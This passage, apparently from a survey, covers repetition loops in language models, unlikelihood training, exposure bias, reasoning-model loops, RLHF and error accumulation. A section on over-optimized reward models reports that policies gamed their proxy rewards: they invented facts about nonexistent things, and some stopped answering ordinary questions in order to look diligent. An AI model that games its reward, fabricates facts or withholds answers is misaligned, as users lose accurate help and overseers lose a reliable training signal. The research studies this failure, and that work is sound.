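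The token-level penalty still uses only reference prefixes, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level version. The model is given 50 words of an article and greedily generates the next 100. The penalty then applies to each generated word that belongs to a run of words the model has already written. The model therefore trains on prefixes it wrote itself, but the penalty only discourages the words it chose and does not supply better ones. This training took only 1,500 updates, half of which were ordinary updates on reference text. The table gives the share of four-word runs that duplicate an earlier run in the same continuation.

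| Training | Greedy (%) | Beam search (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

The sequence-level penalty worked better and did not raise perplexity. This advantage may not come from training on self-written prefixes, because the sequence-level penalty also differs in discouraging only words in repeated runs, rather than all earlier words. Welleck and colleagues also tried penalizing randomly chosen words in the model's own continuations, which reduced repetition too, but less effectively. Part of that benefit may arise because the continuations were greedy, so even random penalties lower the probability of words the model currently ranks first.

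Sequence-level training also cut GPT-2's greedy repetition from 50.6 to 4.2 percent. The retrained model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.49, better than the original's 20.75 but worse than the 15.82 of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles by maximum likelihood alone. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the text of the model trained with both penalties to that of the maximum-likelihood model 82 percent of the time. When the maximum-likelihood model used nucleus sampling instead, the figure was 59 percent, which is not statistically significant, though a small group of language researchers preferred the new model 83 percent of the time. For most readers, a better decoder may have been nearly as good as the new training.

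Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, turned the repetition score into a reward:

$$R=\frac{\text{number of distinct four-token runs}}{\text{number of four-token runs}}$$

The reward is the share of four-token runs in a continuation that are distinct. A continuation of 100 tokens has 97 such runs, so if only 39 are distinct, the reward is 0.40. Training alternated between maximum likelihood, the sequence-level penalty and a policy gradient on this reward. With greedy decoding, a small GPT-2 had 5.6 percent repetition with the penalty alone, 3.2 percent with the policy gradient alone and as low as 0.5 percent with both. Perplexity hardly changed. With top-p sampling at 0.9, all the methods had about 0.7 percent repetition, so the reward helped only with decoders prone to loops.

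Lagutin and colleagues computed the policy gradient on greedily decoded text because training on sampled text worked less well. This departs from the theory, which assumes that texts are sampled from the policy, and makes the method closer to a direct correction of greedy decoding. They also tried Proximal Policy Optimization, a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm, but perplexity became unstable. A formula for repetition is a narrow reward, and later work replaced it with human ratings.

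### Exposure bias, training data and self-reinforcement

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, tested whether loops begin with a mistake. They gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of a web text and decoded greedily, which produced a loop 93 percent of the time. They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the text before a loop must already be unnatural and must put the network into hidden states that human text does not produce.

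Chiang and Chen examined 50 pairs of passages, one written by a human and one generated by GPT-2. Using only the text before the loop, they picked out the generated passage 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Another language model, RoBERTa, also scored the generated text as less natural from the point where the human-written prefix ended. GPT-2's hidden states moved away from those it has on real text. Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias is probably a partial cause of loops.

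They acknowledge that these are only necessary conditions, so meeting them does not establish the cause. Greedy text is blander than human text whether or not a loop follows. RoBERTa also generally scored sampled text below human text, yet sampled text rarely loops. Unnatural text in the prefix is therefore not enough to start a loop.

A competing explanation is that the repetition comes from the training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, recounts the main evidence, which Li and others published in 2023. They divided five datasets by how repetitive the texts were and trained GPT-2 models on the different parts. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. Randomly blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced repetition in the output. Li and others argued that unlikelihood training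 works for the same reason, since it also penalizes repetition in the data. Because these experiments intervened in training, they are better evidence of a cause than Chiang and Chen's comparison. But Li and others noted that they had not measured how much a model's architecture and size contribute.

Vera Zúñiga's census of September 2026 examined that remaining gap in 17 existing models. It started each model from 96 pairs of random tokens and repeatedly appended the most probable next token given only the last two. It then measured the fraction of starts that ended with a single token repeating forever. Two Transformers trained on the same collection of text, Pythia with 160 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 125 million, had fractions of 0.43 and 0.05. The contrast held for Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters and for GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion. Training text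 and size together therefore do not determine this fraction.

The census could not distinguish between the accounts, as Vera Zúñiga stresses. It compared finished models without changing their training, and the model families also differ in details such as training schedule and tokenizer. The property it measured may have little to do with loops in ordinary writing, because it changes when a nine-token prefix is added and disappears in most of the models tested when they can use the last 16 tokens.

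A loop persists because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Jin Xu and others measured this systematically in 2022 and called it the self-reinforcement effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurement to eleven newer models and 200 repetitions and still found the effect.

Self-reinforcement, in which each repetition makes another more likely, can be correct prediction. Suppose one text in a million is a spam page that repeats each sentence with a probability of 0.99, while in all other texts the probability is 0.01. An ideal predictor gives the first repetition a probability of 0.01. After two repetitions it gives another a probability of 0.02, after three 0.49 and after four 0.98, because by then the text is almost certainly spam. A person writing ordinary text would not have produced the four repetitions that justify this prediction.

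In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in a small Transformer trained on walks through graphs. When one training example in a thousand was a walk that went in circles, the probability that the model would circle again rose toward 1 with each lap. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. So a few repetitive texts in the data can be enough to make loops self-sustaining. Something else has to produce the first repetitions, and an unusual prefix written by the model itself could do that. The explanations from data, exposure bias and self-reinforcement are compatible because they concern different stages of a loop.

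### Getting out of a loop

Nucleus sampling makes loops rarer, but Chen and Wang show that it can also make them permanent. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. Plain sampling completes another copy with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the text leaves the loop after one or two more copies on average. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, the decoder can draw only the loop token at each step, so the loop continues for as long as the probabilities stay above the threshold.

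Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times and computed each model's token probabilities along the way. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model, left the decoder no token that would break the loop during the last ten repetitions. With plain sampling, every passage left at least one. A low temperature makes loops harder to escape. If the decoder applies a temperature of 0.7 before truncation, a probability of 0.82 for the next repeated token is enough to exclude every alternative.

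Developers often add a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. But the penalty also discourages repetition that belongs in the text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model that, under a strong penalty, wrote "I cannot help with thus" because it had used "that" before. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes DRY, a more selective penalty that applies only to tokens that would extend a word-for-word repetition. The paper notes that loops remain most visible in long chats, small models on personal computers, and models with parameters rounded to save memory.

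DRY restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks to protect formatting. Chen and Wang found that it therefore misses loops made of short lines. They added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0. DRY itself lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The new penalty without DRY left accuracy unchanged, and one of the 1,800 texts still ran to the limit. Much of the practical problem can therefore be solved at the decoder, without changing the prefixes used in training.

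### The return of loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and developers trained them on cleaner examples of how to follow instructions. Looping returned with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before giving an answer. Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. When they loosened the test to runs of 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as frequent use of a formula in a solution.

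Several of the models were products of distillation, in which a student model trains to imitate a teacher model. Here that meant maximum-likelihood training on text the teacher had written. These are the rates with greedy decoding:

| Model | Training | Looping responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | student | 10 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | student | 30 |
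| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | student of DeepSeek-R1 | 37 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | student of DeepSeek-R1 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76 |

Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's more frequent looping to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's distribution exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. Difficulty also affects looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) looped in 51 percent of responses to hard problems and 13 percent of responses to easy ones.

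Their explanation does not require any mistake in the prefix. At some points in a solution, the teacher usually takes a step forward and sometimes does something easy, such as restating the problem. Suppose that the right step forward is one of n possibilities, each right equally often, and that the student cannot tell which one fits the problem at hand. Let p be the probability that the teacher takes the easy step. The student's average loss is then

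$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where q₀ is the probability the student gives to the easy step and qᵢ the probability it gives to forward step i. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when each equals its weight in this formula:

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding of the teacher always makes progress. The student splits that 0.7 evenly among five indistinguishable steps, giving each 0.14. Restating the problem has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding of the student restates it. If that doesn't help the student tell the steps apart, it restates the problem again. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23, which is also less than 0.3.

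The student here is the best possible maximum-likelihood model for a learner that cannot tell the steps apart. Its total probability of moving forward is still correct, and its errors do not accumulate. This supports Huszár's emphasis on what happens when a model cannot match the target distribution, although it takes greedy decoding to turn the imperfection into a loop.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the mechanism in an 85-million-parameter Transformer, using a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown to be hard to learn by next-token prediction. The model must choose one of five branches or return to the start, and the walks in its training data return with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random.

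In a variant whose training walks sometimes tried a wrong branch first, a temperature of 1 raised success to 72 percent, but the walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it breaks the loop without teaching the model which way to go. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures but wrote much longer solutions than their teacher.

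Loops also formed when no choice was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and started over after a wrong one. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven in the same way on each visit, so greedy decoding kept taking the same wrong branch and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. Every positive temperature tested raised this to about 99 percent. Copying its own earlier choice does not seem to explain the model's repetition, because the second-ranked branch also tended to stay the same between visits, although greedy decoding never took it. Training on walks that favored untried branches removed the loops entirely, without any prefixes written by the model.

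The real models provide some evidence that the prefix matters too. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's solutions where it first reached a contradiction, and let the teacher continue greedily. In all five attempts the teacher found the mistake and solved the problem. They then cut the same solution much later, after the student had repeated its reasoning several times and entered its final loop. This time all five of the teacher's continuations looped. A long, confused prefix can apparently cause looping even in a model that seldom loops on its own text, as exposure bias predicts, but this test used only one solution to one problem.

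Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, dispute the role of size and distillation. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks likely to cause loops, such as long division and logic puzzles, and found no significant correlation between looping and either factor. However, their totals combine two kinds of loop. In the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4 percent at 8 billion parameters to 4.3 percent at 32 billion, while loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. Repeated statements, which are closer to what Pipis and colleagues describe, also fell in the R1-Distill-Qwen series, from 44.9 percent at 7 billion parameters to 36.0 percent at 32 billion. The effect of distillation is less clear, because one distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped only about half as often as Qwen3-8B. Two leading closed models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1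 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better but still looped on about 5 percent of the tasks in their reasoning modes.

Reinforcement learning should reduce loops if they come mainly from models' lack of practice at continuing their own text. The most direct comparison is between Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from another model's solutions, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the same model after a little additional reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 43 percent of the first model's greedy responses and 45 percent of the second's. On LoopBench, with some randomness in decoding, the rates were 41.2 and 41.9 percent. More reinforcement learning might have helped. The sampled texts used for training may also have contained few loops to penalize, because randomness in decoding makes loops rarer.

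Pipis and colleagues expect that hard steps can also cause loops in models trained with reinforcement learning. They liken reinforcement learning to training a model on the best of several of its own attempts, which may still contain steps the model cannot reliably learn. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, looped in only 4 percent of greedy responses, against 37 percent for the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

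## Reinforcement learning from human ratings, 2019 onwards

A person reading a text can object to any fault in it, not just the repetition that a repetition score penalizes. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI began to train GPT-2 on people's judgments, and Gwern Branwen, a writer who experiments with neural networks, tried their method on music. Branwen's account, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, also summarizes the case against training on human text alone.

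Branwen treats maximum-likelihood training as imitation learning and expects it to have the usual flaws of that method. The network has never been trained on its own completions, so it has no way to recover from errors, and a sample that goes slightly wrong may "explode". The network has to imitate bad writing as well as good. It may also have bizarre blind spots, because training does not search for them and fixing them would not improve predictions on a fixed corpus.

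The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole text. This requires ratings for millions of samples, which is too many for people to rate, and no one can write a formula for good music. A second network, the reward model, therefore learns to predict human ratings from a few thousand examples and then rates the remaining samples. Branwen compares it to the discriminator in adversarial training. He expected repetition to be easy to correct, since even a simple reward model should detect a token that occurs 20 times in a row.

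### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, developed the method that Branwen used. They started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters:

1. The model writes four continuations of the same text, and a labeler picks the best.
2. A copy of the model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number r, learns to predict the labelers' choices.
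3. The original model writes two million texts, and Proximal Policy Optimization, a form of policy gradient, trains it on the scores from the reward model.

If the labeler chose continuation b, the reward model's loss is

$$\text{loss}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

This is the softmax again, applied to whole texts instead of tokens. With two texts, if one scores a point higher, the reward model predicts that labelers will choose it 73 percent of the time.

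Such predictions are reliable only for texts like those that the labelers compared. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that keeps the policy π near the starting model ρ:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model. The reward r is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's texts. With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, a summary loses 0.69 points if it has become a thousand times more probable than it was under the starting model.

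The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a cheerful ending earns a reward of 1 and a neutral ending earns 0, and the starting model writes the cheerful ending 10 percent of the time and the neutral one otherwise. The ideal policy writes the cheerful ending 45 percent of the time if the penalty weight β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1. But if the starting model wrote the cheerful ending only once in a million times, the ideal policy would write it only about 2 percent of the time, even with β at 0.1. The penalty therefore makes rare corrections even harder to learn.

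Training on 5,000 human comparisons was enough to improve short continuations. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the text from GPT-2 88 percent of the time when the task was to be positive and happy, and 86 percent of the time when it was to be vividly descriptive. Each continuation was only 24 tokens long, so errors had little chance to accumulate.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons, and the model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles, although they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers disagreed with the labelers' judgments of the references. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*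 (2019) explains that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and that labelers could work fastest by choosing summaries that copied.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate from the model that copied, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained by maximum likelihood on the reference summaries. For Reddit posts, the counts were 26 and 8.

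A reward model trained only on comparisons of the starting model's texts has its own form of exposure bias, because it later has to score texts unlike any in its training data. In one version of the experiment, labelers kept comparing the current policy's texts during training. On Reddit posts, the resulting policy beat the one trained without fresh comparisons by 64 percent to 36. This resembles the advantage of DAgger, but fresh comparisons made no difference for the short continuations, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably.

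### Branwen's trial

Branwen applied OpenAI's code to a small GPT-2 already trained on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes notes as letters. From November 2019 to January 2020, he spent more than 40 hours rating 7,429 pairs of tunes, counting ties twice, over about 23 rounds of training and rating. He had the impression that the tunes repeated themselves less. But in a blind test at the end, he preferred the new model's tune in only 93 of 210 pairs, or 44 percent. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the test does not show that the tunes got worse, but it makes a large improvement very unlikely.

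Many of the runs also collapsed into loops, with the policy repeating the same note or bar. Branwen noticed that the small reward model seemed unable to classify exact repetition as bad. A stronger KL penalty changed how the collapse unfolded but did not prevent it. A model trained on its own loops can therefore still fall into them if the reward model does not penalize them.

Branwen mainly suspects that there were too few ratings. He also compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same text, which makes each choice more informative. A script marked broken tunes as losers, and these comparisons made up most of the final 25,508. They may have taught the reward model about notation errors rather than music.

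### Larger models and more careful labeling

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarizing Reddit posts with larger models, about 65,000 comparisons and much closer contact with the labelers. The labelers now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a maximum-likelihood model ten times as large. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

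In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the many kinds of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. They first trained GPT-3 by maximum likelihood on labelers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on labelers' rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Labelers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, in 85 percent of comparisons with the original GPT-3 and in 71 percent of comparisons with GPT-3 given examples of good answers in its prompt. When the request contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

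### What the gains prove

As in the GAN comparisons, several things changed at once. The model trained on its own prefixes, the target became text that labelers like rather than average human text, and the model could concentrate probability on fewer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues list the mismatch between training and generation prefixes as one of three faults of maximum likelihood. The other two are that it penalizes an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym, and that it makes models imitate poor writing.

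Ouyang and colleagues' first stage trained the model on demonstrations with teacher forcing, so the reference text was new but the model still saw only prefixes written by people. Labelers already preferred this model to GPT-3 with a good prompt, so better reference text produced part of the gain. After the second stage, they preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-trained model 73 percent of the time. But that stage also added a large amount of human judgment, so the extra gain need not come from training on prefixes the model wrote itself. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the obvious control, a model trained on an equally costly set of high-quality demonstrations.

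Choosing among samples can also improve text without further training of the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n texts, and the one with the highest reward model score is kept. When Stiennon and colleagues used this method, selecting by reward model score produced much better summaries than selecting by ROUGE. This selection discarded the worse samples but did not change the model's parameters, so the model's behavior after a mistake stayed the same.

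Stiennon and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model in their final comparisons, which helps to rule out peakedness. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most probable, so it could not have produced their gains. A reward model could still favor whole texts that were already probable. If the reward were simply a text's log probability under the starting model, the ideal policy would be

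$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

which is a sharpened version of the starting distribution. But among summaries from the feedback-trained model, log probability predicted labelers' choices no better than chance, while the reward models were right 62 percent of the time. Unlike the translation gain that a constant reward reproduced, this one seems to depend on what the reward measures.

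To isolate the effect of self-written text, researchers need to keep the objective fixed and change only who wrote the samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes this possible. It trains the policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model, using a loss that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\rho(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\rho(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

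Here y_c is the chosen text, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the policy raises the chosen text's probability relative to the rejected one's. Either text can come from another model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies suggesting that training on fresh samples from the current model often works better than training on a fixed collection.

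This is better evidence for training on self-written text, but the advantage may not come from learning to recover from mistakes. Fresh samples also show the first mistakes the current model makes, so training can prevent them. However, text from outside can teach a model behavior that it would not reliably produce on its own, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training*.

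### Over-optimized reward models

Reinforcement learning finds blind spots, as Branwen wanted, but it also finds the reward model's. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

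Gao and others devised a way to study this in 2023 without paying labelers, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people, and a smaller proxy learns to imitate it. The policy trains on the proxy's scores, and researchers track the gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used this design with policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They measured the share of the policy's apparent gain that the gold score did not support:

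$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

After 600 training steps, the share was between 41 and 66 percent, depending on the models. The gold score leveled off but hardly fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. In a trial with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further after its peak.

The policies learned whatever their proxy rewarded, and neither proxy distinguished true answers from false ones. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, towns and novels that do not exist, policies trained on a proxy that favored confident detail invented facts in 97 to 100 percent of cases, up from 83 to 95 percent before reinforcement learning. Policies trained on a proxy that favored displays of diligence stopped answering 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

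More explicit criteria do not prevent over-optimization. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell to about 28 percent, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. New human feedback on the policy's latest texts can help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model only slows over-optimization, with smaller gains each time.

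### Lost diversity

Models also produce less varied text after this kind of training, but reinforcement learning is not always the main cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared published versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

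| Version | Maximum likelihood on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The largest losses of diversity came from teacher forcing on text that other models had written. The Think version learned from only two such models. Preference training with DPO reduced the Instruct version's diversity by another 23 points. The reinforcement learning in both versions used checkable rewards, so these figures do not measure how much diversity would be lost by training with a reward model based on human ratings.

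Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the decline remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63 percent of their diversity but wrote the better story in more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity and won only about half the time. The Think and Instruct versions' stories improved as they became less varied, so a preference for them does not by itself show that the models learned to handle their own mistakes.

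### A judge during pretraining

All these methods begin after a model has finished pretraining on human text. Self-Improving Pretraining, which researchers at Meta introduced in January 2026, uses a judge during pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, divide each document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens. The candidates for those tokens can include the original text, a rewrite by an existing well-trained model, and up to 16 continuations by the model in training. A judge, also an existing model, scores the candidates, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the best candidate to the worst. Each example starts from a human prefix, so the model's own text never exceeds 128 tokens.

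Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for 2,000 steps. When they trained it for quality, its continuations beat the original model's 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent after ordinary further pretraining. Its average score on standard knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 47.6 to 50.8. When they trained it for factuality, its factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6.

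Their safety experiments come close to separating the effect of training on the model's own text from the effect of the judge. Win rates are again measured against the original model, on ordinary prefixes and on prefixes with unsafe content.

| Further training | Judge | Ordinary prefixes (%) | Unsafe prefixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | no | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Rewrites | no | 52.7 | 50.6 |
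| One continuation by the model | no | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Rewrite and one continuation | yes | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| Original text and 16 continuations | yes | 73.6 | 77.7 |

When the model was trained on its own text without a judge, it began to produce meaningless strings of words and symbols. Training only on rewrites, which were a better target for teacher forcing, hardly affected quality. The large gains required a judge that could compare the model's own continuations with other text.

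When training from scratch, Tan and colleagues used maximum likelihood on whichever candidate the judge preferred. With the original text and a rewrite as candidates, the new model beat the fully pretrained Llama on 5.3 percent of ordinary prefixes. Replacing the original text with the model's own continuation raised this to 32.4 percent, but lowered the win rate on unsafe prefixes from 25.8 to 12.1 percent.

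The size of these gains is uncertain. In the quality experiment, the same model judged the training texts and graded the results, which risks over-optimization for that judge. In the safety experiments, a different judge chose the training texts, and the win rate on ordinary prefixes was lower but still substantial, at 73.6 percent. Tan and colleagues also generated all the graded texts with greedy decoding, so some of the wins may come from avoiding repetitive loops that sampling would have prevented.

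## Do errors accumulate with length? Measurements and theorems, 2019 to 2025

Swapping the prefix while keeping the model fixed directly measures how much harm self-written prefixes do. Training with rewards can't isolate this harm because it changes too many things at once. If errors accumulate, the harm should grow as the prefix gets longer.

### Swapping the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a 16-layer Transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. (*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* is a later version of the same paper.) Each trial started with 20 words of human text. The next 20 to 60 words came either from the same human text or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more words by plain sampling, and only these counted in the results.

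The first measure was the score of text generated after human prefixes divided by the score of text generated after the model's own prefixes, so 1 means no difference. For BLEU and four other automatic scores, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 at every prefix length. But these scores are insensitive, since the BLEU ratio rose only to between 1.06 and 1.10 when He and colleagues shuffled all the words of the human prefix.

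A more sensitive measure compares the model's next-token distribution with the true one, which must be known. He et al. therefore used a large trained network as the true distribution and trained a 4-layer network on text generated from it. The small network was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia compared with 24 for the large one. Yet its predictions were only about 1 to 3 percent further from the true distribution after its own prefixes than after the large network's, and this gap did not tend to grow with prefix length. After shuffled prefixes, its predictions were almost 90 percent further away.

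Human raters also found little difference between continuations of human and model prefixes. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations 3.74 after a 20-word human prefix and 3.72 after a 20-word model prefix. With 60-word prefixes, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. The gap was larger, 0.11 to 0.13 points, when raters judged how well the continuation fitted the prefix, but it did not clearly grow with prefix length. Some gap in fit is expected because the model's prefix is itself worse text to fit.

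He and colleagues also had the model continue writing after a shuffled prefix before they scored it. The damage shrank as the model wrote more, an effect they call self-recovery, whereas a feedback loop would have made it grow. However, a shuffled prefix is obvious damage and may be easier to recover from than a fluent falsehood such as "Spiders have six legs".

A model could fail this test badly. Suppose people begin texts with A and B equally often, but the model begins with A 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that its next prediction is exact after B and off by 0.4 after A. Its average error is then 0.20 on human prefixes and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. He and colleagues argue that maximum-likelihood training is unlikely to produce such a model. If A was common in the training text, the model writes A often, but it has also been trained on many continuations of A. The argument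 is less convincing for strange prefixes that are individually rare but that together make up a large share of what a heavy-tailed model produces.

On the same measure, RankGAN, which starts from maximum-likelihood training, still did slightly worse on its own prefixes than on reference ones. ScratchGAN, which does not start that way, mostly did better on its own. So adversarial training can remove the mismatch without improving the text.

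### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022 with a measure based on the εT² bound from imitation learning. They define the error at a prefix as the KL divergence between the human next-token distribution and the model's, with the arguments in the same order as in maximum-likelihood training.

Let ε be the average of this error over human prefixes, and let R(l) be its expected sum over the first l tokens when the prefixes come from the model. The excess accumulated error, in percent, is

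$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=100\cdot\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon}{l\,\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.5 nats and the errors over 100 self-written tokens add up to 65 nats, the excess is 30 percent. A model that predicts equally well on both kinds of prefix has an excess of zero.

The experiment tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The distribution of human text is unknown, so a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles served as a substitute. The tested model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and extended them to a total length of up to 512 tokens. The table gives the excess error for six decoding methods and the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one.

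| Decoding | Excess error (%) | Repeated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.75 | 15.6 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.37 | 16.9 |
| Plain sampling | 39.37 | 18.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.71 | 22.2 |
| Greedy | 60.96 | 89.9 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.72 | 80.9 |

Arora and colleagues report that the excess error grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. They conclude that errors do accumulate. They also found that log perplexity, computed up to different lengths, correlated almost perfectly with the average error on human prefixes (0.9997) but much less with the average error on the model's own prefixes (0.40).

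The term "near-quadratic" overstates the effect. If the excess rises linearly to 61 percent at the end of the text, doubling the length multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 if errors did not accumulate and 4 if growth were quadratic. An excess of 61 percent is also far below the theoretical worst case, which for about 460 generated tokens is nearly 46,000 percent.

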